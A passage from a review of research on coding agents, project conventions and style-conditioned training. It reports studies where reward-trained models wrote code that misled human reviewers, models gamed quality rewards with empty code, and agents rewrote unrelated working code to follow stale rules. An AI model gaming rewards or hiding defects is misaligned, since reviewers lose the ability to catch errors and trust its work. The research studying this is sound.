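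2. **Infer unstated norms.** A model looks for patterns in the code. Jinja's `first` and `random` functions both pick an item from a list, and both return a special "undefined" value if the list is empty. The model might guess that every function that reduces a list to a single value does the same.
3. **Check for counterexamples.** The system compares the guess with other functions. `last`, `min` and `max` fit, but `sum` returns 0 for an empty list and `join` returns empty text. RepoNorm therefore narrows the norm to functions that select an item. A further check accepts the norm, rejects it or holds it for review, using the project's change history if necessary.
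4. **Deliver the norms.** The agent gets the accepted norms as text files arranged by folder, with the evidence for each, and chooses which to read.

The third step matters because an agent with the broader rule might have "corrected" `sum` and broken templates that rely on getting 0.

To test RepoNorm, He and colleagues built a benchmark, RepoNormBench, with 121 tasks from six Python projects and 160 norms that applied to them. Three models did every task with and without the system's norms:

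| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All norms followed, without RepoNorm | 65.6% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| All norms followed, with RepoNorm | 72.6% | 68.7% | 63.4% |
| Contribution norms followed, without | 33.8% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Contribution norms followed, with | 49.2% | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| Tasks passing all functional tests, without | 59.5% | 44.6% | 30.6% |
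| Tasks passing all functional tests, with | 68.6% | 52.1% | 36.4% |

The agents improved most on contribution norms, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, notes about changes, style and type annotations. They already followed about 88% to 96% of the norms about how the program should behave, and RepoNorm made little difference there.

The gains in functional success were not statistically significant. Few patches passed all the tests and followed all the applicable norms. The three models produced ten, six and two such patches with RepoNorm, compared with four, three and one without it.

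A model judged 86% of a sample of 300 accepted norms to be correct in every detail, but the accepted norms fully covered only 22% of the 160 norms in the benchmark. When a second model accepted more of the uncertain norms, coverage rose to 52.5% and precision fell to 75%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a wrong rule does. A wrong rule that leads an agent to change working code, as in the `sum` example, could easily do more harm than a missing changelog entry.

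### Scores for repository fit

Many of RepoNorm's checks cover specific obligations, such as whether a patch updates the changelog. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a broader score in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, closer to what reviewers mean when they say code belongs in a project. They turned recorded sessions between developers and agents into benchmark tasks, and a model gave each new patch 0, 1 or 2 points for clarity, design and "repository fit", which covers how well the patch matches neighbouring files, tools and configuration.

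A score of 0 means a fault serious enough to block the change, and 1 means acceptable. The model scores every patch three times. To pass, the patch needs a median total of at least 3 out of 6, and no category may get a 0 more than once.

This quality check rejected 2.1% of the patches that passed functional tests in public projects and 12.6% of those in one company's project. Lu and colleagues link the higher rate to the company's strict architectural boundaries and local conventions. That is plausible, but the check combines all three categories, and the two samples involved different tasks and mostly different models. Both rates are also far lower than in METR's study, where maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the test-passing patches, although some of those patches had functional faults.

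Four of the company's engineers reviewed the criteria for a sample of tasks and endorsed 99.6% of the repository-fit criteria. Their review did not cover the scores the model gave using the criteria.

A patch with a high score for repository fit conforms to the project, but it may still be hard to review. Zhu, He, Lu and their colleagues didn't time people reviewing the agents' code or count the defects that reviewers missed, so their results show that developers can make code more conventional, but not how much reviewing time this saves.

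### Common faults in instruction files

Developers usually write a project's agent rules by hand or have an agent generate them. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a collection of 9,470 instruction files from 4,463 GitHub repositories. The files' contents range from architecture outlines to references to particular functions.

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, looked for six common faults in the files of 100 popular open-source projects. They found at least one in 91 files. These are the counts after they removed false positives:

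| Fault | Files |
|---|---|
| Repeats style rules that automatic tools already check | 58 |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Includes instructions that only a few tasks need | 29 |
| Has never changed since its creation | 24 |
| Contains contradictory instructions | 16 |
| Points to another document without explaining its purpose | 14 |

One project's instruction file gave two different locations for new components, `packages/ui/components` and `packages/components`. An agent can't follow both instructions, and a reviewer who knows only one may think the agent made a mistake.

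Some of the other faults are less certain. For example, a short file that has never changed may still be correct. The list comes from 14 articles of advice, and dos Santos and colleagues didn't test whether the faults make agents perform worse. But the most common fault suggests an easy improvement, which is to leave formatting to automatic tools. That makes room in the file for rules that a formatter can't enforce, such as the one that only stores may query the database.

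### Whether instruction files help agents finish tasks

Instruction files don't seem to help agents solve many more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The agents solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks with these files than without them, not a significant difference. Files the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 2 points, also not significantly, and raised the cost by 23%.

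*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) likewise found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The 17 tasks were enough to rule out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 points, but not a smaller one. Most failures came from choosing a poor design or connecting the parts wrongly, not from lacking information that the file could have supplied.

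However, passing tests doesn't measure whether an agent followed a project's conventions. Both versions of the overdue-invoices page pass the same tests, so a file that led every agent to use the three layers might not change the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally follow the instructions in these files, and they recommend including only requirements an agent wouldn't otherwise know, such as unusual conventions, and leaving out general project overviews, which didn't help.

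Some evidence links instruction files for agents with code quality. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) scored how hard the control flow in open-source projects was to follow before and after the projects adopted coding agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, this complexity rose by 53% in those with no instruction files or similar configuration and by 27% in those with some. But teams that write such files may also be more careful in other ways, and the researchers present the link as a hypothesis to test.

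### When the rules are out of date

Agents follow written rules so readily that an outdated rule can do damage. The code around AI configuration files usually keeps changing, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that developers in 441 company repositories had never modified 73.8% of these files after adding them.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed. For example, the file had an instruction to report progress with `print`, while all the existing code used Python's logging tools. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project, they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

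Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Besides an unfamiliar new function, a reviewer would have had to check a median of 198 deleted lines unrelated to the task.

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for the written standard in all 39 trials, even where it led to worse code. According to Xu and Wu, one outdated rule in that study required agents to store money as floating-point numbers, although the existing code used whole cents. Floating-point numbers can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. In Python, for example, three charges of 0.1 don't add up to exactly 0.3, so a billing program might treat a fully paid invoice as unpaid.

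Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to training that ranks instructions above tool output. This training protects agents from malicious commands hidden in files or web pages, but it also gives an outdated rule priority over the current code. They added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling agents to follow the code when it disagrees with the documentation. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewrites.

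That result fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, since agents might follow any clear statement of what to do in a conflict. A stronger test would be to put the same sentence in a file that the agent opens with a tool.

The sentence also helps only if the existing code is right. Suppose the billing team writes a rule against floating-point amounts before converting its old code. An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence might keep using them. For a planned change, the team would do better to state that the new rule takes precedence, as Zhu and colleagues did.

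### Copying old defects

Existing code can also contain errors nobody has noticed. For example, the billing program's older queries include cancelled invoices by mistake. If an agent copies those queries and the maintainer checks its work against them, both are relying on the same faulty code.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether agents copy security flaws in this way. The researchers prepared 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent filled in a missing piece of code where a mistake could let the program read or write memory it shouldn't. The tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check, such as making sure that a position lies within a block of memory. The researchers then tested the agent's code with an input known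 to trigger the flaw.

All five agents wrote less secure code when similar existing code was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91% to 42%. The prompt didn't mention existing code, so agents copy it to some extent even without the request that Zhu and colleagues included.

The 35.4-point difference includes both the harm from bad examples and the help from good ones, because the C and C++ tasks had no neutral version. A second experiment measured the two effects separately. Agents wrote new web applications in a folder that was empty, contained secure applications, or contained insecure ones. Existing insecure applications lowered the share of new ones that were correct and secure by 3.4 points on average, and existing secure applications raised it by 4.4. These effects are much smaller, probably because the agents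 didn't need the existing code to do the task.

Telling agents to match the project's style made the problem worse. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 25 to 49 points with no extra instruction and 39 to 55 points when the prompt said to follow the existing structure and style. Warnings about copying bugs or general reminders about security reduced the gap to between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, agents also benefited less from secure examples when warned about copying bugs than when told to follow existing style, so the warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code of any kind.

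The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. Three of them, when asked whether their flawed code contained any bugs, identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Yet the agents rarely mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A team could therefore have the agent check its own code before a person reviews it. But Sun and colleagues asked this question only about flawed code, so they didn't measure how often the agent would flag sound code.

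The team could also correct its old queries before asking for new ones. Once all the old queries exclude cancelled invoices, an agent that copies them will write the right condition, and the maintainer will be comparing the new query with correct code.

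## Training models to write in a given style

An agent that takes its conventions from files has to find them again in every session. A team that can change a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, could instead train it to write in the team's style by default. Ideally, the billing team's model would split a new page into a route, a service function and a store function without first opening the existing code.

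Researchers have tried four main ways to do this:

| Method | What goes in | What training optimises | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Code by one developer or organisation | The probability of that code | A separate model for them |
| A vector per user | Code by many people, labelled by author | The probability of each person's code, given their vector | One shared model and a short list of numbers per person |
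| Contrastive training | Pairs of snippets in the same or different styles | Similarity within a style compared with similarity across styles | An encoder that turns code into a style vector |
| Reinforcement learning | Programming tasks and a way to score answers | The average score | A model that tends to write high-scoring code |

All four are forms of style conditioning, which also includes giving a model examples or written rules at run time. In *Personalization of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between adapting a model to one user, to a group of similar users, and to people in general. They note that adapting to one user requires enough data about that user. In code review, the three levels would be a particular reviewer, a team that shares conventions, and programmers as a whole, and only the first two have much to do with structural familiarity.

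### Fine-tuning on a developer's or organisation's code

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) tried this for 136 developers who contributed to Java projects at Apache and Spring, two open-source organisations. They took methods to which a developer had added lines, hid some of the new code, and trained a model to predict it. This training raises the probability the model assigns to the developer's code, and so lowers the code's surprisal. They tested whether the model could exactly complete the developer's later changes, up to 50 tokens at a time.

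With the smallest model, fine-tuning on a developer's own code significantly increased the number of exact matches for 41 of the 136 developers. Fine-tuning on the whole organisation's code did so for 87. The average gain from the organisation's code was 7.8 percentage points at Apache and 2.8 at Spring, though a few very large gains pulled up the Apache figure.

The organisations' advantage came from having more data. A single developer supplied between 1,000 and 46,600 training examples, while the organisation's set often had hundreds of thousands. When the researchers cut the organisation's set to the same size for 20 developers, training on the developer's own code worked significantly better for five and significantly worse for none. So a developer's own code is more useful per example, but most developers don't write enough of it.

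Some of the improvement came from knowing the codebase, not from style. In one case, a method had to fetch a value, which the project's other code did by calling `readProperty`. The fine-tuned model made the same call, while the general model suggested something wrong. In the billing program, this kind of knowledge might lead a model to call `find_unpaid_due_before` instead of writing a duplicate.

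The largest model in the study, Code Llama, came out in 2023, and the models had only the method they were completing as input. A current coding agent can open the neighbouring files and find `readProperty`, so fine-tuning might help it less.

The training data also came from what people had written, not what they had reviewed. A technical lead who checks every change but writes little code would supply few examples, and the files she has reviewed would be a better guide to what she knows.

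### MPCoder

Keeping a separate model for every developer is expensive. Dai, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced *MPCODER*, which they describe as the first system to generate code in many users' styles with a single model. They trained Code Llama on answers to Java exercises from a teaching platform. One dataset had 50 users with an average of 115 programs each, and the other had 1,121 users with an average of 31.

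Training has two stages:

1. **Explicit features.** A tool called Checkstyle looks for 25 style attributes in each program, such as lines over 100 characters. Each attribute has its own vector. The model sees two programs whose lists of attributes differ by one, and has to name and explain the extra attribute. This teaches it what each vector stands for.
2. **Implicit features.** Each user gets five more vectors, which the system places before the exercise in the model's input. Training adjusts them to make that user's own answers more probable. They can capture habits that no Checkstyle rule describes, such as calling a variable `tmp` rather than `number`.

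In the second stage, the researchers also train a "style adapter", which produces a second set of token probabilities for the user. The system mixes these with the general model's probabilities:

P = g × P(style) + (1 − g) × P(general)

The weight g lies between 0 and 1, and the system recalculates it at each step. For example, if the general model gives `tmp` a probability of 10%, the style adapter gives it 50%, and g is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, or 20%.

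A contrastive term in the training objective teaches the adapter to distinguish between users by rewarding it when its internal state resembles the correct user's features more than any other user's.

Each additional user needs only about 20,000 numbers, compared with 6.7 billion for a full copy of the model. The researchers compared MPCoder with the original Code Llama and with a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only part of the model, separately for each user. They measured style on a scale from 0 to 100 and correctness on 164 Java problems with tests:

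| | Style score, 50 users | Style score, 1,121 users | Problems solved, 50 users | Problems solved, 1,121 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 48.7 | 46.3 | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning per user | 64.1 | 61.1 | 28.6% | 22.6% |
| MPCoder | 64.5 | 66.2 | 31.3% | 26.2% |

With plenty of code per user, MPCoder did about as well on style as separate fine-tuning, without losing correctness. With less code per user, it did better on style than separate fine-tuning but solved about 4 percentage points fewer problems than the original model. Both methods lost correctness here, perhaps because a few dozen student programs are poor training data.

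### The Coding Style Score

The style scores in the table come from a measure that Dai and colleagues invented, the Coding Style Score. For each program, Checkstyle produces 24 numbers, each showing how often the program breaks a certain rule. The score compares the generated program's numbers with those of a reference program by the same user:

score = 1 − D(generated, reference)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they do not overlap. For example, if half of the reference program's violations concern line length and half concern braces, but all of the generated program's violations concern line length, D is about 0.31 and the score is 0.69.

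The checklist that Zou and colleagues used for pull requests inspired the measure, whose 24 rules cover much the same things and have the same gaps. A program could score 100 without using any of the user's own words or dividing up the task as the user would.

The formula is also a questionable fit for this data. The 24 violation rates need not add up to 1, as the parts of a probability distribution do, and the definition doesn't rescale them. If it did, a program that breaks two rules 5% of the time each would perfectly match one that breaks both every time.

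The same 24 rules are among the 25 attributes that MPCoder learns in its first stage, so the test partly measures whether the model learned the rules it was trained on. When the researchers removed those attributes, the score for the 50-user dataset fell from 64.6 to 58.2, still well above the original model's 48.7. The attributes therefore account for only part of the gain.

As a check, five people with more than four years of Java experience each answered 60 questions about which of two programs was closer in style to a reference. They chose MPCoder's program in 43% of their answers, the one from per-user fine-tuning in 37%, and the one from a third method in 12%. The Coding Style Score ranked the three methods in the same order. This suggests the score tracks visible resemblance, but the five people did not review the programs or look for bugs.

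### Style2Code

MPCoder needs a set of past programs to learn an individual's style. In *Style2Code*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to use an example supplied at run time instead. Their system consists of a style encoder and a generator.

A program first measures 34 features of the example. Fourteen describe naming, such as the average length of names, and nine describe spacing and layout. The other eleven describe structure, including function length, the number of arguments and how deeply functions call one another. The encoder then turns these 34 measurements into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

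Contrastive training teaches the encoder which differences matter. Two snippets from the same file form a matching pair, and snippets from different files or authors form mismatched pairs. For a snippet z with matching partner z⁺, the loss is

−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, zⱼ)/τ)]

where "sim" measures how similar two vectors are, the sum runs over the candidate snippets, and τ is 0.07. The fraction is the probability of picking out the right partner. If the similarity is 0.9 for the partner and 0.7 for a single other candidate, this probability is about 95%. Because τ is so small, even modest differences in similarity count for a lot.

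The generator, based on Google's Flan-T5, rewrites existing code to match the style vector. Its training penalises departures from the wording of a target program and differences between the output's style vector and the target's. For training data, the researchers had three AI models, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, write variants of about 18,000 Python snippets. The system therefore learned differences between AI-written versions, which may be unlike the differences between two colleagues' code.

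Style2Code's output matched the wording of the reference programs more closely than that of any other system tested. It scored 0.317 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlapping word sequences, and the next best system scored 0.285. On style similarity it came third with 0.196, behind Qwen (0.222) and MPCoder (0.214), although the paper's abstract presents it as the leader on this measure too. MPCoder's own style measure is also abbreviated CSS, but the one used here covers only the 14 naming features, so scores on the two are not comparable.

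Nobody knows how much correctness Style2Code gives up, because the researchers did not run its output against tests. They checked that the training variants worked, and an AI judge gave the output a single score for correctness and style combined. Overlap with a reference can't replace testing, because it would hardly change if the system changed "<" to "<=" in the overdue-invoices query.

### Rewards for readable code

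Fine-tuning and style vectors need examples of the desired style, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same task, and training raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average.

If the score covers only quality, the model can get full marks without doing the task, because an empty function, for example, has no badly named variables. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code, describes one by Yao and colleagues in which a model learned to write empty code or only comments. Methods that avoid this problem also reward the model for correct code, usually checked by running tests.

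Kadam also compared three kinds of training on the same open-weight models. One fine-tuned the model on solutions that passed their tests and raised no warnings from code-analysis tools. Another used pairs of passing solutions and taught the model to prefer the one with fewer warnings. The third used reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests without warnings. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B:

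| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Readability and maintainability (1–5) | New contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 27.7% |
| Retrieved style-guide passages and secure examples | 20.1 | 4.16 | 28.9% |
| Best of four attempts | 19.2 | 4.48 | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 4.54 | 27.3% |
| Preferred pairs | 15.1 | 4.51 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 4.51 | 28.1% |

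In every row except the first, the model made four attempts and a program picked one, using the example tests and the analysis tools. Reinforcement learning, which optimised the number of issues, reduced it by a third compared with picking the best of four attempts by the untrained model. But the readability score, which another AI model assigned, was almost the same, and none of the methods significantly changed the share of contest problems solved.

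Other rewards combine several scores. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) adds up weighted terms for valid syntax, warnings from the linter Ruff, closeness to the original model, and an optional task-specific score. A team could use the optional score to reward code that follows its architecture, since a program can easily check rules such as whether a routes file queries the database.

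The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes PPO-Coder, a method that rewards a model for code whose syntax tree and data flow resemble those of a reference solution. This captures more of a program's structure than formatting rules do, but it encourages the structure of whichever solution the researchers chose, which may not be familiar to a particular reviewer.

Many style rewards measure general readability. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) includes instructions for an AI critic of code style to rely on "established principles, not personal preference." Such a critic might object to the name `od_inv` even in a project whose reviewers have used it for ten years.

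### Learning from edits and merge decisions

A project's history contains evidence of what its developers prefer. *Themis* (2026) uses commits from GitHub, treating a developer's change to existing code as a sign of which version is better. Its benchmark tests reward models, which score code for use in training, in eight programming languages and on five qualities, one of which is readability and maintainability.

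These preferences come from many projects, but a team could collect its own. If the maintainer changes `fetch_late_bills` to `list_overdue` before merging an agent's code, the two versions form a training pair that differs only in the name. A long enough record of such edits would be direct evidence of the style she wants.

Merge decisions contain much less information. A rejection could be due to a bug, an unfamiliar design or an unwanted feature, and an acceptance doesn't show that the review was easy. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) treats acceptance and review effort as separate prediction targets because they are not interchangeable. A model trained only on merge decisions might write code that the maintainer accepts after an hour of reading.

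### What the measures leave out

A single structural mistake, such as putting a database query in the billing program's routes file, shows how little of structural familiarity these measures cover:

| Measure | What it compares | Would it detect the misplaced query? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (Giagnorio and colleagues) | A short completion with the developer's own code | No, because the file and method are already fixed |
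| Coding Style Score (MPCoder) | Violations of 24 Checkstyle rules | No |
| Style similarity (Style2Code) | 14 features of names | No |
| BLEU-4 (Style2Code) | Shared word sequences | Not reliably, because different wording has the same effect |
| Issue counts (Kadam) | Warnings from analysis tools | Only with a rule written for the project |

Some of Style2Code's 34 features relate to decomposition, such as function length, but its style similarity score leaves these out. Style2Code acknowledges that the features may miss high-level architectural choices. The training data is also a limitation, because a student's answer to a short exercise has almost no architecture to copy.

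The person whose style the model copied did not review the output in any of these studies, and none of them measured review time or the number of defects found. The closest is the comparison by five Java programmers, who judged only how much programs resembled a reference. The results therefore show that training can change a model's style, but not that the change makes review easier.

### Training or examples at run time

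A model trained to write in a team's style doesn't need the team's examples in its input for every task, and it may pick up habits that nobody has written down. It can also be cheaper to run. Giagnorio and colleagues found that a small model fine-tuned on an organisation's code completed code about as well as a general model more than ten times its size.

The training doesn't have to cost much. Kadam paid $5,900 for all the fine-tuning in the comparison, and each run took between several hours and a few days. Getting access to the model's weights is a bigger obstacle, because the companies behind the strongest models don't release them. A team would also have to repeat the training whenever it switched to a newer model.

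Instructions and examples are more flexible than training. If the billing team decides to report errors in a new way, it can add one sentence to its instruction file, and the experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents will usually follow it. To train a model on the new convention, the team would first need new examples, because all its existing code would follow the old one.

An instruction file can also be tailored to one developer. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to build a "skill", a set of instructions for an agent, from a developer's past sessions. A program first extracts the developer's messages and looks for patterns in how she communicates, works and corrects the agent. A second step checks each proposed rule against the sessions and keeps, revises or removes it. The method avoids assumptions about languages and frameworks, so the skill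 mostly describes how the developer likes to work with an agent, not how she structures code.

The developer can read and correct such a file, unlike a vector of 20,000 numbers. This matters most when the model picks up a mistake along with the style. If a team fine-tunes a model on the billing program's old queries, the model may learn to include cancelled invoices. If the team later corrected those queries, an agent that copies them would stop making the mistake, but it would stay in the fine-tuned model's weights until the team retrained the model.

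## Whether assistants should be trained to match their reviewers

In a safety document for its coding agent Codex, OpenAI (2025) described using reinforcement learning to train the underlying model to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences", follow instructions precisely, and run tests until they pass. That training concerned people's preferences in general, but a team could go further and train a model to write the way its own reviewers expect.

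### The case for matching

The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Reviewers' time is scarcer than code.
2. Familiar code takes less effort to understand.
3. A reviewer who spends less effort on understanding has more attention left for errors.
4. Training can make a model's code familiar.

There is good evidence for the first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that autonomous coding systems quickly produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. Automated reviewers do some of the work, but they don't necessarily save people time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

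However, unfamiliar structure is only one reason a change takes long to review. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a change's correctness from its "reviewability", and point out that a correct change can still be hard to review if it lacks a rationale, evidence of testing, or a person who will answer for it. An agent could put the overdue-invoices query in the right file, and the change could still lack all three.

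The second premise is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. People completed plan-like programs faster than unplan-like ones, and programmers reviewed their own code 20% faster than an assistant's. Neither experiment varied a project's conventions while keeping everything else the same.

The third premise is the weakest, partly because it relies on the same saved time as the first. If familiar code saves the maintainer ten minutes, she can use them to look for errors or to start on the next pull request. A team short of reviewers will probably want her to start on the next pull request. She might still read more attentively in the time she spends, because she has less to work out, but nobody has tested this.

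Researchers have trained models to copy how people name things and lay out code, but have hardly tested whether training can do the same for architecture. Ma and colleagues attribute agents' failure to reuse existing functions to their disposition, not to a lack of information. If so, training could help where better prompts don't. But Zhu and colleagues found that a written rule worked in nearly every trial for conventions that a team can put into words. The case for training is therefore stronger for habits like reuse than for choices like the format of an ID. Since reuse is welcome in almost any project, a model developer could also train for it once instead of once per team.

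### Lower vigilance

One objection is that reviewers will check less carefully when code looks the way they expect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people oversee a coding agent when nothing looks wrong. The 36 participants each used an agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

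Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task with failed checks, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others. But if the effect is real, it gives reason to doubt that leaving an agent's code unfamiliar would keep reviewers alert, since they would soon get used to that too.

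The experiment shows that people can be careless with an agent's code when there is no project style to reassure them. It didn't vary familiarity, so it leaves open whether familiarity makes this worse by raising c, the reviewer's threshold for reporting a problem, without raising d′, her ability to tell good code from bad.

Feedback might be a better remedy for carelessness. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before that and 51% afterwards. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but a team could easily try feedback by telling reviewers which defects later turned up in changes they had approved.

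### Frozen habits

A model that matches a team's code will also match its mistakes, such as the billing program's old queries that include cancelled invoices.

Training on reviewers' decisions could also reinforce faults that reviewers don't mind. For example, they don't seem to object much when agents duplicate functions, but Huang and colleagues warn that a developer may later fix a bug in the original function and overlook the copy. Rewarding the model for approval wouldn't train it to stop making copies.

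But a team can choose what the model should match by training it only on code that follows the conventions the team wants to keep. Zhu and colleagues also recommend recording the reasons behind design decisions. If the billing program returned IDs as strings only because an old export tool required that format, people and agents who read a note explaining this would know they could drop the convention once the tool was gone.

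This takes work, and it only helps with habits the team knows about. Nobody would have thought to remove the faulty queries from the training data before someone noticed the fault.

### Disagreement among reviewers

Most projects have more than one reviewer, and reviewers don't all expect the same code. Two developers rarely choose the same name for a variable, and maintainers sometimes reject patches that their own project once merged. Programmers disagree even about questions with a right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether programs were correct, and the correlation between two people's judgements was only 0.63.

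A model that suits one reviewer can therefore slow the others down. For example, three people might each review a third of a project's changes. If matching the first person's habits shortens each of her reviews by ten minutes but lengthens each of the others' by five, the team saves no time overall. If each developer had a personal agent, the project would also end up with a mixture of styles, and everyone who read the code later would have to cope with all of them.

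Training an assistant to match the project's conventions instead of a person's avoids most of this problem. Each reviewer may find the code slightly less natural than her own, but all of them have to know those conventions anyway. This approach won't help much in a new project, or in one whose reviewers disagree about the conventions, because the team has to agree on them before it can train a model to follow them.

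### Better designs that look strange

A model that always writes what the maintainer expects will never show her a better design. In the design-pattern experiment by Prechelt and colleagues, engineers made fewer errors adding a feature to separate wrappers than to one large class full of flags. A team used to flags would have found the wrappers unfamiliar, and a model trained to match that team would have added another flag.

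Nobody has measured how often this kind of training would make a project miss a better design. An agent could limit the loss by following the convention in its code and suggesting the alternative in the pull request's description. The maintainer could then decide on the design without holding up the feature. But she would have to read the suggestions, and she would soon stop if most of them were poor.

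### Conventions or approval

A developer who wants familiar code can reward two quite different things. One is conformity to stated conventions, such as the rule that only stores may query the database. The other is the reviewer's approval, or a prediction of it. An approval rate depends on three quantities:

A = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of changes that are correct, a is the share of correct changes that the reviewer approves, and b is the share of defective changes that she approves by mistake. Take an invented reviewer with q = 70%, a = 90% and b = 30%. She approves 63% + 9% = 72% of all changes. Training could improve this figure in two ways:

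| | Correct changes (q) | Defective changes approved (b) | Approval rate (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 72% |
| The code gets better | 80% | 30% | 78% |
| The defects get harder to see | 70% | 50% | 78% |

The approval rate alone doesn't distinguish the last two rows, so training that rewards approval would treat them the same. Any habit that hides defects from reviewers will earn a higher score, and training will strengthen it even if the assistant has no intent to deceive.

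Models can also exploit stated criteria. *Sphinx* (2026), which trains models to write review comments, rewards each comment for covering the items on a checklist. Longer comments tend to cover more items, which can encourage padding, so the system penalizes length. A developer can notice padding and correct the reward, but defects that get past the reviewer are much harder to notice because she is the person who was supposed to find them.

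Approval also can't be used directly for training, because developers respond only after a model has written its code. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) pairs review comments with records of whether developers acted on them, and describes training code generators on this data as future work. That training would need a second model to predict how developers would respond. The second model would learn the reviewers' blind spots from its data and probably have others as well.

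### The two-test experiment

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of a reward that imitates a hurried reviewer. In a pilot study, they noticed that people judged programs largely by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. So they trained a small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to solve programming problems with a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 if it didn't. They counted a test as simpler if more of the original model's programs passed it.

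Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The researchers determined whether each program was correct using the full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, but the share of correct programs barely changed:

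| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the students judged wrongly | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs they approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. The third suggests that the students weren't simply putting in less effort.

After training, the model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Before training, the students could often locate an error because it was in a clearly separate function. Afterward, they relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs now often passed. When the researchers trained a model on the full set of tests instead, it solved more problems and misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

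The model got no reward for style, such as familiar names or a sensible division into functions, and its programs became less modular. The experiment is therefore a reason to avoid rewards that stand in for approval, but not a reason to avoid matching conventions. Rewarding the usual decomposition might even have preserved the helper functions, though the researchers didn't try this.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll question that paper's results. They found that the training software had truncated about a third of the programming problems, so the model sometimes lacked information it needed. The software also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code.

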